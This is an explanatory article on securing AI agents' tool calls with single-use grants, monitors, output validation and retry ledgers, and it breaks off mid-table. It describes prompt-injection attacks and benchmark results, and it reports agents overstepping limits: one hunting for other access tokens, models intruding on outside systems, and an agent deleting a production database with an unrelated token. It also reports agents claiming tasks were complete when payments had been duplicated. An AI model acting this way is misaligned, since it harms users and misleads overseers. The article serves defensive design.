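# One-time tool access, runtime checks and output validation as controls on AI agents

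## How a tool call becomes an action, and where it can be stopped

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools and reading their results in a loop. The tools are ordinary programs that send messages, move money, edit files or run commands. A language model on its own produces only text, so an agent can affect the world only through tool calls, which are structured requests from the model to run a named tool with given arguments. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools that appeared between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools.

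Three kinds of control act on these calls. A single-use grant permits one specified call and becomes invalid once that call is made. It replaces standing permission, such as an API key (a secret string that a service accepts as proof of access), which an agent can use repeatedly. A monitor is code outside the model that checks every proposed call against a fixed set of rules, its policy, and allows or refuses the call. Output validation checks both the call the model proposes, before it runs, and the result the tool returns, before the model uses it.

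### One turn of the loop

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a $100 electricity bill saved in a file. The agent has a tool for reading files and another, send_money(recipient, amount), for making payments from the user's bank account.

An ordinary program called the harness surrounds the model and does the work that the model cannot. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The harness combines the agent's instructions, the descriptions of its tools, any relevant memory and the user's message into a list of messages called the context. It passes the context to the model and appends the text that the model returns. If that text contains a tool call, the harness extracts the tool's name and arguments, runs the tool and appends the result as well. The model then reads the longer context and produces more text. The loop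 ends when the model signals that it has finished or when the harness reaches a maximum number of steps.

For the electricity bill, the model first proposes to read the file. The harness reads it and adds the text, including the payee's account number, to the context. On the next turn, the model proposes send_money with that account number and the amount 100. The harness sends the request to the bank with a credential that proves it comes from software the account holder has authorized. The bank moves the money, the harness adds the bank's confirmation to the context, and the model tells the user that the payment went through.

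The model never handles the money and need not see the credential. Surapani and colleagues observe that the user who requested a task, the actor that chooses the action, the program that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be different parties. A valid credential shows the bank that the request came from the right software, but not that the user wanted this particular payment.

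The path is often longer than in this example. The NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) describes one in which a client library translates the model's request into protocol messages, a server matches the request to a tool, the tool carries it out, and the result returns along the same path. Any of these programs could include a check, but that check would not constrain what later programs do.

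### Three sources of a harmful call

The bill may contain a prompt injection, which is text in material the agent reads that makes it follow someone other than its user. For instance, a line in the file might give a stranger's account as the payee's new one. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why this is so hard to prevent. In SQL injection, an older attack, someone slips a command into a database query, for example through a web form. Developers can prevent that completely because a database engine can keep commands separate from data. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token, a fragment of text, from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection.

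Other harmful calls happen without an attacker. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's 2026 article about its coding agent's permission system, describes a user who said "cancel my job". The agent searched the computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to somebody else. An agent choosing between two payees with similar names can make the same mistake.

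The third source is a model that pursues its task recklessly. After an authentication error, one of Anthropic's agents began searching configuration files for other access tokens instead of asking for permission. In much more serious incidents in 2026, Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. In its September assessment of those incidents, Anthropic defined recklessness as a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. The models had no goal beyond the exercise. A reckless agent whose first payment fails might look for a second account to pay from.

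Anthropic argues in the auto mode article that the defence is to block the action, whatever led to it. The advantage of controlling the tool call is that nobody has to work out why the model made it. But the check still needs some information about what the user authorized, because a $100 payment to the wrong account looks very much like one to the right account.

### The confused deputy

Operating system designers met a version of this problem long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write to any file there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. The company's billing records were in the same directory, and one user gave the name of the billing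 file. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

The compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its licence, and could not specify which one it was using for a given write. Hardy could not blame the code that wrote the output, since it had been correct until the compiler received its licence. Forbidding the name of the billing file would have helped little, because the directory held other sensitive files. Hardy's remedy is the capability, which both identifies a file and authorizes its holder to write to it. The user supplies a capability for the debugging file, and the compiler uses it to write the debugging output instead of using its own authority.

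An agent paying a bill is in a similar position to the compiler, because it acts with the user's authority over the account but takes the recipient from a file that someone else wrote. Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a way around authorization, in which untrusted content takes effect with the user's authority. David C accepts the comparison but thinks a language model is worse, an "inherently confusable" deputy. The compiler's programmers could at least have kept track of which file name came from the user. A model picks the recipient from a context that mixes trusted and untrusted text, and the finished call carries no reliable record of where the account number came from. Something outside the model has to record that provenance. David C recommends using safeguards that do not rely on a language model and assuming that, in the worst case, an attacker can do whatever direct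 access to the agent's tools would allow.

Least privilege, a principle from 1970s research on shared computers, guides the design of such safeguards. It means that every program and user should have only the privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to examine after a misuse. An agent that has to pay one $100 bill needs permission to make only that payment, but an API key for the account may let it empty the account.

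Complete mediation means that the system must check authority for every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. This requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. Designers should also be skeptical of any shortcut that reuses the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed. Standing permission is such a shortcut, because someone decided once that the agent may use the account and every later payment relies on that decision. For agents, Surapani and colleagues propose deciding authorization at each tool call.

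Existing agents often fall well short of this. Pirch and colleagues examined four popular open-source agents, OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw, treating the model as an untrusted computer user and the harness as the operating system. All four mixed trusted and untrusted data in a single context and enforced file-access limits at the same privilege level as input processing, so no boundary protected the checks from the processing they were meant to limit. Written security instructions to the model can't replace such a boundary, because only the model applies them and later text in the context can override them. AWS's *Secure agent tool usage*, a guide for companies that build agents, lists relying on the agent's own reasoning as a common fault.

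### The controls along the path

The first chance to intervene comes after the harness reads the bill and before it adds the text to the context. A validator can remove or flag anything in the result that looks like an instruction to the agent. This is the only check in the sequence that can act before hostile text reaches the model. However, it works only if the validator recognizes such text, and the validator is often a second language model with the same weakness as the first.

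Next the model proposes the payment. A validator can check that the recipient is a well-formed account number and the amount is positive, and perhaps also that both fit the user's request. The developer has to trust whatever the validator checks against, whether a formal description of the tool's arguments or an interpretation of what the user meant. AWS warns that developers often check the values that users type in but not the ones that the model generates, because they assume a model cannot produce malformed output.

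These two forms of output validation, one for the model's proposed call and one for the tool's result, are easy to confuse, partly because the literature names them from different points of view. Anthropic places its check on tool results at the "input layer", since results are input to the model. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) instead names its checks relative to the tool. Its "Tool-Input Firewall" removes private data that the task does not require from the arguments of the proposed call, and in the paper's tests it helped mainly against attempts to steal such data. Its "Tool-Output Firewall" removes suspicious instructions from the result. Validating only the call or only the result leaves the other unchecked.

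A monitor also works on the proposed call, and might allow payments only to accounts on a list. The developer does not have to trust the model, but must trust whoever wrote the rules and the facts the rules rely on, such as the list itself or a record of provenance. The developer must also be sure that no call can reach the bank without passing through the monitor.

A single-use grant applies last, at the point where the credential would otherwise give access to the whole account. It permits one payment of a specific amount to a specific recipient. The model's later behaviour then matters less, because a second payment would need a second grant. But the bank or the harness must reliably record that the grant has been used, and whoever issued it must have checked the right call. If the user approves a payment to a thief's account, the grant will allow it.

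All of these controls assume that the user is honest, that nobody has tampered with the model, the harness or the defence, and that anything a tool returns may come from an adversary. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) states these assumptions explicitly. The findings on OpenClaw and related systems are a reason not to assume that the harness is free from tampering.

### How researchers test the controls

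Many tests of such controls use *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built for the purpose. It simulates an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each setting has working tools, a set of ordinary user tasks and a set of attacker goals. In the bank, for example, one user task is to pay a bill stored in a file, and one attacker goal is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The benchmark pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting, so the bank's 16 tasks and 9 goals give 144 test cases. The original version had 629 cases in all. Version 1.2.1, which *SecOPD* (2026) uses, has 949 because the number of workspace cases grew from 240 to 560.

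In each case the benchmark plants the attacker's text in something the agent will read during the task. After the run, ordinary code checks in the simulated world whether the bill's payee received the money and whether the attacker did. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

This gives three measures. Attack success rate is the share of cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of cases in which it completes the user's task despite the planted text. Debenedetti and colleagues count a case toward this last measure only if the attack has had no side effects. *SecOPD* counts any completed user task, so an agent that pays both the bill and the attacker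 raises both utility under attack and attack success rate.

A control that refuses every call would have an attack success rate of 0% but complete no ordinary tasks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues, for example, count a safe refusal as a failed attack. Attack success therefore means little without success on ordinary tasks next to it. In their tests of an agent based on GPT-4o, a detector of injected text lowered attack success from 57.7% to 8.0%, but it also lowered success on ordinary tasks from 83.0% to 41.5%. Inaction can also make a defence look better than it is without anyone intending it. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reports zero attack success on AgentDojo under the default instructions, but in the runs that the researchers inspected, the agent had often put off financial actions whose details were incomplete. The researchers wrote a second set of instructions that pushed the agent to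 act on its own, to reduce this effect.

AgentDojo also provided an early test of least privilege. In one defence, the model chose the tools it would need before reading any untrusted data, and could then use only those. This cut attack success to 7.5%, largely because many user tasks only require reading, while the attacks require sending or paying. In 17% of cases, though, the tools for the user's task were also sufficient for the attack. For example, an agent that needs send_money to pay an electricity bill can use the same tool to pay an attacker. Limiting which tools the agent may use cannot separate the two payments, so the control has to check the call's arguments, such as the recipient.

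Most of these tests use fixed planted text, which makes the defences look more effective than they are. Ma and colleagues had a language model rewrite the text over six rounds, told only whether each attempt had worked. Against an agent based on GPT-4o-mini and protected by a filter called PIGuard, the attack success rate rose from 0.0% to 28.0%. PIGuard also cut success on ordinary tasks by between a quarter and a half on every model they tried. A low attack success rate may also be due more to the model than to the control. With no defence, the fixed attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 in only 0.3% of cases.

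Ma and colleagues also sorted the user tasks by how much each request left to outside content. Without a defence, the fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5% of cases where the user had not specified the action, as in a request to do everything on a to-do list at a web address. In the other two groups, where the user had at least named the action, the rates were 63.9% and 43.3%. The electricity bill falls between the extremes because the user specifies the action and the amount, but the recipient comes from the file.

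## Permission for a single call: what it contains and how it is spent

Suppose the user's bank account holds $20,000 and the harness pays the $100 electricity bill with an API key for that account. The key still works after the payment, for any amount and any recipient. If an attacker steals it or tricks the agent into misusing it, the whole balance is at risk, plus whatever the user deposits before someone cancels the key.

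A grant that allows b uses of at most m dollars each sets the user's maximum loss in advance at b × m dollars. For the electricity bill, b is 1 and m is $100, so the user can lose at most $100, whatever the model has read. A grant for four weekly grocery orders of up to $150 each would put up to $600 at risk.

A program outside the model has to enforce both the amount and the number of uses. A thief could empty the account by repeating the $100 payment 200 times if the bank didn't count uses, or with a single larger payment if it didn't check the amount. These limits apply to each grant separately, so they protect little if the agent can get new grants for the same approval.

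The possible damage from a payment is easy to calculate because the loss can't exceed the amount paid. Other calls have no such number. One deletion can remove a scratch file or a company's only copy of its records, so a grant to delete has to limit the damage by specifying what the agent may delete.

### A deletion with a token for domain names

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where developers try out changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider.

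To do this, the agent searched for an API token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domain names, but Railway accepted it for every operation, including deleting volumes. The deletion took one call and nine seconds. The newest backup that Crane could restore was three months old, and when customers arrived at the rental companies the next morning, their reservations were missing.

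Mahmoud Abdelwahab's account for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, matches Crane's on the token and the call, but the two sides disagree about whether PocketOS could have avoided the problem. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens had no scopes at all. Abdelwahab lists narrower types, including a single-project token that customers can restrict to one environment, but concedes that the token creation process did not make the right choice obvious. Railway later recovered all the data and made deletions through its API reversible for 48 hours, as they already were in its dashboard.

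A limit on the number of uses would not have helped, since the agent needed only one. The token was not tied to a specific operation. A grant to add a domain name would not have matched a request to delete a volume. Crane's written project rules prohibited destructive actions, but only the model applied them. Crane also published the agent's explanation of which rules it had broken. The agent wrote it after the event, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, but the record of the call does not depend on the explanation.

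Nobody attacked PocketOS, but Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested attacks on agents that hold real privileges in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools*. Their test environment, GrantBox, connects agents to 10 real tool servers with 122 tools for managing cloud systems, databases, email and files. They generated 100 ordinary requests and 50 malicious ones, and had a language model add a plausible reason to each malicious request. They then tested four models in two agent designs, with 500 attacks on each combination and no added defence.

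In the first design, ReAct, the agent chooses each tool call after seeing the result of the previous one, and attack success averaged 90.55%. In the second, Plan-and-Execute, the agent writes a complete plan before it starts, and attack success averaged 79.05%. Planning helped Gemini 3 Flash most, lowering its attack success rate from 94.6% to 74.6%, but DeepSeek-V3 did slightly worse with a plan. The models sometimes asked for confirmation before an irreversible action, but attacks aimed at destroying data still succeeded in 73% to 93% of cases under Plan-and-Execute.

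These rates come from four older models and one set of attacks. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, resisted AgentDojo's fixed attack almost completely without a defence. Zhang and colleagues also did not test whether grants would have reduced the damage. Their results are a reason not to rely on the model's judgment as the only limit on a privilege. Requiring approval for every call could burden the user, however. An ordinary request in GrantBox needed 5.67 tools on average, so the user would have to approve five or six calls for one task.

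### The fields of a grant

A grant has to identify the call it permits closely enough that no other call fits. Six fields do most of this work.

| Field | For the electricity bill | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The user who approves the payment and the program that may use the grant | Anyone who copies the grant can use it, and the bank cannot tell whose authority it carries |
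| Tool | send_money | Approval for one operation works for another, as with the domain-name token |
| Argument hash | A fingerprint of the recipient and the amount | Someone can change the recipient or the amount after approval |
| Resource | The user's current account | The money can come from the savings account instead |
| Expiry | Ten minutes after approval | A forgotten approval still works months later |
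| Nonce | A random number issued for this approval | Someone can present the same signed approval again |

The hash is a short value that a program computes from the arguments. In practice, nobody can find two different sets of arguments with the same hash, so changing the recipient changes the hash. An exact hash works when the user knows the amount. When the final price is uncertain, the grant has to state a maximum instead, the m in the loss bound. The grant also needs a count if it allows more than one use.

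An expiry check can fail when a time stamp is in the future. For *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) built a prototype that checks signed records and permission tokens before an agent can delete files. One test record had a time stamp 600 seconds in the future. The program subtracted that time from the current time, got a negative age and accepted the record as fresh. Leong corrected the check. Exploiting the flaw would have required the signing key or someone authorized to sign.

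A grant that names a resource but leaves the arguments open gives an attacker more options. In another of Leong's tests, the token allowed deletions anywhere in a temporary directory, and a correctly signed record contained hostile instructions. When those instructions named a target inside the directory, the agent deleted something there in 31 of 42 trials. The token permitted these deletions, although nobody had approved them individually. No file outside a token's scope was deleted in any of the full test's 1,350 trials.

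### From proposal to spent grant

*SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) sets out a complete procedure for such grants, the Secret-Use Delegation Protocol, which has three roles. The requester, normally the agent, proposes a call. The authorizer, normally the user, approves or refuses it. The custodian is a program that keeps the secret, such as the bank credential, and uses it only for approved calls. It can run on the user's machine or as an online service.

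For the electricity bill, the model proposes send_money with the payee's account number and the amount 100. The custodian then puts the call into its canonical form, one fixed way of writing it, so that calls with the same effect compare as equal. A hash protects only the exact characters that go into it. If a program joins the account number and the amount without a separator, account 4417 with amount 100 gives 4417100, and so does account 441 with amount 7100. The two payments then have the same hash, and an approval for one would work for the other. The user's device and the custodian must also write the call the same way, or the user may approve one thing while the custodian reads another. The canonical form must include everything that affects the outcome. If it omits the currency, an approval for 100 dollars could be used to send 100 pounds.

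Next the custodian issues a nonce and sends it with the call to the user's device, which displays the payee and the amount. The display must show everything in the canonical form and come from software that the model cannot influence. Otherwise the user might see the electricity company's name above a thief's account number. The agent waits for the user to respond. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* describes a workflow that pauses at this point until a person responds, and recommends deciding in advance what happens if no one does.

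If the user approves, the device signs a value that combines the call with the nonce:

β = H(label ‖ r ‖ H(o))

Here o is the call in canonical form, together with its expiry, its permitted number of uses and the party allowed to redeem it. H is the hash function, r is the nonce, and ‖ joins two strings. The label is a fixed text that stops anyone from reusing the signature for another purpose. The device signs β with a private key that never leaves it. Changing any detail of the payment changes H(o) and therefore β, so the signature no longer matches.

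The device sends the signed grant to the custodian, which redeems it. The custodian first removes the nonce from its list of unused nonces, or rejects the grant if the nonce is not on the list. It then checks that the grant has not expired and names the custodian as the party to redeem it. Finally, it recomputes β from the call it received and verifies the signature with the user's public key. The nonce stays off the list even if one of these later checks fails, so an attacker cannot try different versions of a payment against the same nonce.

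If everything fits, the custodian makes the payment and marks the grant as spent. A grant for several uses stays open until the custodian has counted that many uses or the grant expires. Yu and colleagues also let the user sign an ordered list of calls in one step, which would reduce interruptions in a task with five or six calls, but the user then has to review the whole list at once.

In a small test of the last step, Leong resubmitted 452 tokens to the prototype immediately after their first use, and it rejected them all. This shows that the code worked as intended within a single running process. Leong did not test simultaneous requests or whether counters survive a restart. The result comes from an October 2026 revision that withdrew several of the first version's claims and was released without the code.

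### Carrying a token or never holding the secret

Even a single-use token is a risk if the agent carries it, because someone who can read the context might copy the token and use it first. The loss stays within b × m, which is far better than losing the account key. Many agents do carry the account key, a practice Yu and colleagues call authorization by exposure. They cite an audit of 17,022 agent skills (add-on packages for agents) that found exploitable and persistent credential leaks in 520.

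In SUDP, the agent writes its call as usual but puts a reference where the key would go. The reference names the bank credential but gives no access to it. The custodian substitutes the real key only after redeeming a grant. An attacker who takes over the agent can therefore propose payments but cannot steal the key from it. This works only if the custodian is separate from everything the model's output can steer, including the harness. SUDP would therefore move the bank credential out of the harness, which held it in the earlier description of the payment.

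Yu and colleagues define four core properties that a solution must have. Authorization verifiability means every call that runs traces back to an approval by the authorizer. Operation binding means the approval works only for the operation it names. Use boundedness means calls stay within the approved count and expiry. These three properties rule out misuse of the secret, while the fourth, confidentiality under requester compromise, rules out its theft through the agent.

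The paper compares SUDP with ten other approaches, including the usual practice of giving the agent a reusable token. Password vaults and similar products can keep the secret away from the agent, but they do not tie each use to an operation the user approved. Protocols for delegating authority to agents are better at recording who authorized what, but they leave a reusable credential with the agent. By the paper's definitions, none of the ten fully achieves operation binding. The people who designed SUDP also wrote these definitions, so its good score is hardly independent evidence. The distinction between hiding a key and limiting its use is still useful, because a product may do only one of them.

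The proof that SUDP has the four properties relies on standard cryptographic assumptions and the conditions already described, namely a complete canonical form, a faithful display and no relevant changes after approval. Nobody has yet checked the proof by machine. The protocol adds little delay. In the authors' test, a call through it took 1.21 milliseconds, against 0.45 for a direct call with a key. The test used a program in place of the user's device and did not include the time a person needs to read and decide.

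The custodian stores the secret in encrypted form, and the user's device sends the decryption key with the approval. A thief who copies the stored data therefore cannot read the secret. An attacker who controls the custodian while it is making a payment can read it, and Yu and colleagues leave that problem to specialized hardware. An attacker who controls the user's device can approve anything.

The protocol also carries out whatever the user signs, including a correctly displayed payment to a thief. Yu and colleagues have not measured how much effort approvals would take in realistic work, and they do not expect people to approve everything. Calls that use none of the user's credentials, such as a web search, bypass the protocol. For frequent low-risk calls, such as reading an inbox, the user can sign a standing grant with an expiry but no limit on the number of uses. The agent still never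 sees the secret, but b is unlimited, so if the grant covered payments, losses would have no bound until it expired. Yu and colleagues leave open how finely to divide permission.

### Payments as a precedent

Banks in the European Union have worked under similar rules for years. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) covers strong customer authentication, in which the payer proves their identity with at least two of something they know, something they have and something they are. This produces an authentication code, which the bank may accept only once.

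For remote electronic payments, the regulation adds dynamic linking. The payer must see the amount and the payee, the code must be specific to both, and any change to either must invalidate the code. The bank must also protect the information on the payer's screen from tampering. These requirements closely match the argument hash, the nonce and the faithful display in SUDP. The regulation also covers batches, where the code must be specific to the total amount and the named payees.

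It also allows exceptions, which resemble grants with more than one use. A payer who sets up a series of equal payments to the same payee has to authenticate only for the first. Banks may skip authentication for remote payments of up to €30 if earlier payments since the last authentication total no more than €100 or number no more than five. This is a legal version of the b × m bound, with one cap on each payment and another on the total or the count. The EU is now revising the wider framework. Agence Europe's *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026) reported in April that the member states' ambassadors had approved a package including new rules on strong authentication.

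Payments are an easy case, because the amount and the payee cover most of what the payer cares about. A command that changes a database has no equally short summary. Yu and colleagues also point out that bank procedures assume the user deals directly with trusted software. When an agent prepares the payment, the request comes from a model that may have read a thief's instructions.

Several payment protocols for agents already use limited grants. OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* describes a single-use payment token with a maximum amount and an expiry. The corresponding request in the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* marks the permission as one-time and includes the maximum amount, currency, merchant, checkout session and expiry. Most fields in the table above have a counterpart there, although the amount is a maximum rather than an exact figure.

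The payments company Stripe offers a similar arrangement for its Link wallet. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* explains that the agent submits a spend request, which the user reviews before the agent receives either a one-time card or a shared payment token. Stripe also plans to let users set spending limits. *The Shared Payment Granted Token object* shows that the token's record contains the maximum amount, the expiry and the amount already taken, which a service needs to enforce a cap across several payments.

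Not every token is limited to a single use. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reports that Stripe also describes its shared payment tokens as reusable, revocable and limited by time or amount. Each of those tokens is tied to one seller, but Stripe also gives agents tokens from Mastercard and Visa that, according to American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce*, work with any seller that accepts the cards. Anyone estimating the possible loss from a token has to check how many times it can be used, its spending limit and which sellers can accept it.

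AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* comes closest to SUDP. The merchant signs a description of the purchase. The user signs two mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment, and both contain a hash of that description. The user signs on what AP2 calls a trusted surface, which must not rely on a language model. If the user is present, they see and approve the exact purchase.

A user who will be away signs open mandates in advance, which limit what the agent may buy. The agent later signs a specific purchase within those limits. An open mandate includes the agent's public key, so a thief who copies the mandate cannot use it without the agent's private key. AP2 also recommends the shortest expiry that leaves enough time for the task.

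The limit on uses is the weak point. AP2 forbids the shopping agent to present an open mandate again unless its previous attempt was rejected, which is meant to stop it from making several purchases with one approval. But the shopping agent has to follow this rule itself, and AP2 also warns that "the Agent itself is a potential attacker". An agent manipulated by a prompt injection could sign two purchases with different merchants, each within the user's limits. Neither merchant would know about the other purchase, so a party that sees both payments, such as the provider of the payment credential, would have to count the purchases.

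## Retries and duplicate actions: why single-use tokens need a record of use

Suppose a user confirms one transfer of $500, and the issuer (the program that creates grants) gives the agent a single-use token for it. The bank makes the transfer, but its acknowledgement gets lost. The agent can't tell whether the money moved, so it asks to make the transfer again. The first token has been used, so the issuer creates a second one. This token is new and correct in every field, so the bank sends another $500.

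*Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) calls this semantic replay, meaning that an authorization takes effect more often than the user allowed, although no token works twice. Leong's prototype would not have caught it, because the agent never resubmits a token. The b × m loss limit also fails, because every new token puts another $500 at risk.

### What the user authorized

To count uses correctly, the issuer has to count something that stays the same when the token changes. Xu and colleagues call this the authorization instance:

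α = (σ, e, b)

Here σ identifies the action, including the user, the operation, its complete arguments and the account or other resource it affects. The confirmation event e records the user's approval of that action and has its own identifier. The budget b is the number of times the action may run. A token only represents α, and many tokens can represent the same α.

The confirmation event e distinguishes a retry from a second payment. If the user sends the same person another $500 next week, σ is the same, but the user confirms again, which creates a new e with its own budget. The user's device must send the same e whenever it resends a confirmation, or one tap could count as two approvals. The program that runs the call and the session it runs in are not part of α, so changing them does not create a new authorization.

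The issuer then has to maintain three bounds:

N_issue(α) ≤ b

N_admit(α) ≤ b

N_effect(α) ≤ b

N_issue is the number of uses the issuer makes available, N_admit is the number of uses it allows to start, and N_effect is the number of transfers the bank makes. The user cares about N_effect, but the issuer directly controls only N_issue and N_admit.

### Issued, Prepared and Committed

CapLease, the system Xu and colleagues built, enforces the bounds with a ledger, a database whose records survive a crash. The ledger has a slot for each permitted use, and each slot moves through three states.

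When the user confirms the transfer, the issuer creates a record with one slot in the state Issued. A uniqueness constraint on the pair (σ, e) stops the database from storing two records for the same action and confirmation. If the agent asks again after the lost acknowledgement, the issuer finds the existing record and returns it instead of creating a new permission.

Before the call runs, the executor (the program that will send it) must move the slot from Issued to Prepared. The database checks the old state and writes the new one in one atomic step, so no other program can act in between. If two executors try at once, one succeeds and the other fails because the slot is no longer Issued. If the check and the change were separate, both executors could read the slot as Issued before either changed it, and both would make the payment.

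Real systems make this mistake. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) reports a test that sent 50 rounds of 20 simultaneous requests to a live service for x402, a protocol for paying for web services. In 6% of rounds, the buyer received the product twice for one payment. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, found a similar fault in software that pauses an agent until a person approves an action. When several processes resumed the same paused task at once, every one carried out the approved action in 36 of 40 test configurations. Khan's fix makes each process claim the approval in the shared database before acting, so that only one proceeds.

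Moving the slot to Prepared also creates an idempotency key, an identifier sent with a request so that the receiving service performs it only once:

k = H(ν ‖ j ‖ tool)

H is a hash function, ν is the identifier of the ledger record and j is the slot number. The executor sends the key k with the transfer, and the bank returns a receipt containing the same key. The ledger checks the receipt and moves the slot to Committed.

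Suppose the executor crashes after sending the request. When it restarts, the slot is still Prepared, which means the bank may or may not have made the transfer. The executor sends the request again with the same k. If the bank has already made the transfer, it returns the earlier result, and if it hasn't, it makes the transfer now. Xu and colleagues killed and restarted processes in 12,000 tests covering twelve points of failure, and found no duplicate effects when the receiving service enforced the key. They also tested CapLease with budgets of 1, 2, 5 and 10 uses. Agents never exceeded a budget and could still use every legitimate budget in full.

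### When the receiving service ignores the key

The ledger and the bank are separate systems, so no single atomic step can update both. The ledger can ensure that only one executor starts the transfer. But if the bank ignores the key, an executor recovering from a crash must either resend the transfer, which may pay the recipient twice, or give up, which may leave the recipient unpaid. The third bound therefore fails, though the first two still hold. Xu and colleagues confirmed this with a service that ignored keys, where crashes after the effect but before the receipt produced duplicates.

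Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that checking the account before resending a request cannot always prevent a duplicate payment. Suppose a transfer request times out. It may be lost for good, or it may be delayed and the bank will still carry it out. The agent cannot tell which has happened until the delayed transfer appears in the account. To always complete the task when the request is lost, the agent must resend it by some time T. If the request is instead delayed by more than T plus the time a transfer takes to appear, the agent will still resend it, and the bank will pay twice.

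Waiting helps if the agent knows the longest possible delay. In Li's simulated services, when delayed requests took effect after 90 seconds, waiting 120 seconds before checking gave the correct number of effects in 99% of runs. When the delay varied from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour gave the correct number in only 84% of runs, and the average run took 49.9 simulated minutes. When a program automatically attached idempotency keys to every write, 94% of runs had the correct number of effects, at 1.5 minutes per run.

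Stripe returns an error if a request reuses a key with different arguments. It can delete a key once it is at least 24 hours old, after which the same key starts a new request. An executor that recovers from a two-day outage therefore can't safely rely on the old key. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does not accept an expired key as grounds for a retry. If the available evidence can't settle what happened, the system can leave the outcome as unknown or hand the task to an authorized person.

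Many tools don't advertise any way to make retries safe. The Model Context Protocol has a label for tools whose calls are harmless to repeat, but the protocol does not enforce it, and the label does not supply a key. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) found that 26.0% of 98,291 tools had none of the four standard labels. A tool can still accept a key as an ordinary argument, but developers have to check each tool to find out whether it does.

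The harness should create and store the key, because not all models handle keys reliably. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna the correct key along with an invalid one. Luna reused the correct key in 39 of 40 cases when the prompt called the invalid key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra reused the correct key every time.

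Calculating a key from the call can also go wrong. The method in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) calculates the key by hashing the agent's identity, the type of action, its content and a time window. A retry gets a different key if the harness recalculates it in the next window, and two identical payments that the user intends within one window get the same key. CapLease avoids both problems because its key depends on the ledger record and slot, not on the time or on how the agent writes the call.

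### How often agents repeat a call

Xu and colleagues tested three model families on 282 high-risk actions with four kinds of uncertain outcome. They ran each combination three times, for 10,152 runs in all. The agents requested an equivalent call again in 39.8% of runs.

| Cause of uncertainty | Runs with an equivalent repeat request |
|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | 58% |
| Timeout | 46% |
| Ambiguous result | 31% |
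| Delegation or restart | 24% |

The overall rate ranged from 36% to 44% across the model families. These figures count requests, not completed duplicates, so they measure how often an agent makes a request that a weak control could fail to block.

Li tested newer models that could check what had happened, and counted duplicate effects. After a timeout in which the action had succeeded, six frontier models duplicated it in only 0.5% of runs, because they usually checked before retrying. When the request was still in progress, they produced duplicates in 56% of runs. When the network delivered a request twice, duplicates occurred in 74% of runs. The agent sees no error in that case, so only a key sent with the first request can help.

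Offering an optional key on every write reduced duplicates from 28% to 4% across the four models in that test. Automatic retries without keys, however, lowered the share of runs with the correct number of effects from 72% to 50%, because the software resent the request before the model could check. The agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs with a duplicate, so a user who read only the final report would usually have had no reason to look for one.

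Agents can also be too reluctant to retry. Retinraj (2026), in *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security*, tested cases where the first write had never happened. Agents recovered correctly in 39 of 576 runs under the original instructions and in all 576 under clearer ones. Forbidding repeated calls would leave some payments unmade in such cases. A stable key lets the agent retry without knowing whether the first write happened.

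### Comparing the controls

Checking whether a call is allowed is separate from counting how many times it is used. Xu and colleagues compared controls for both on 282 workflows. Progent, PACT and AIRGuard check whether the agent has authority for a call, while SUDP is the single-use grant protocol from the previous section. The table shows how often each control let a failure through.

| Control | Unauthorized first call | Changed arguments | New token for a spent approval | Same token used twice |
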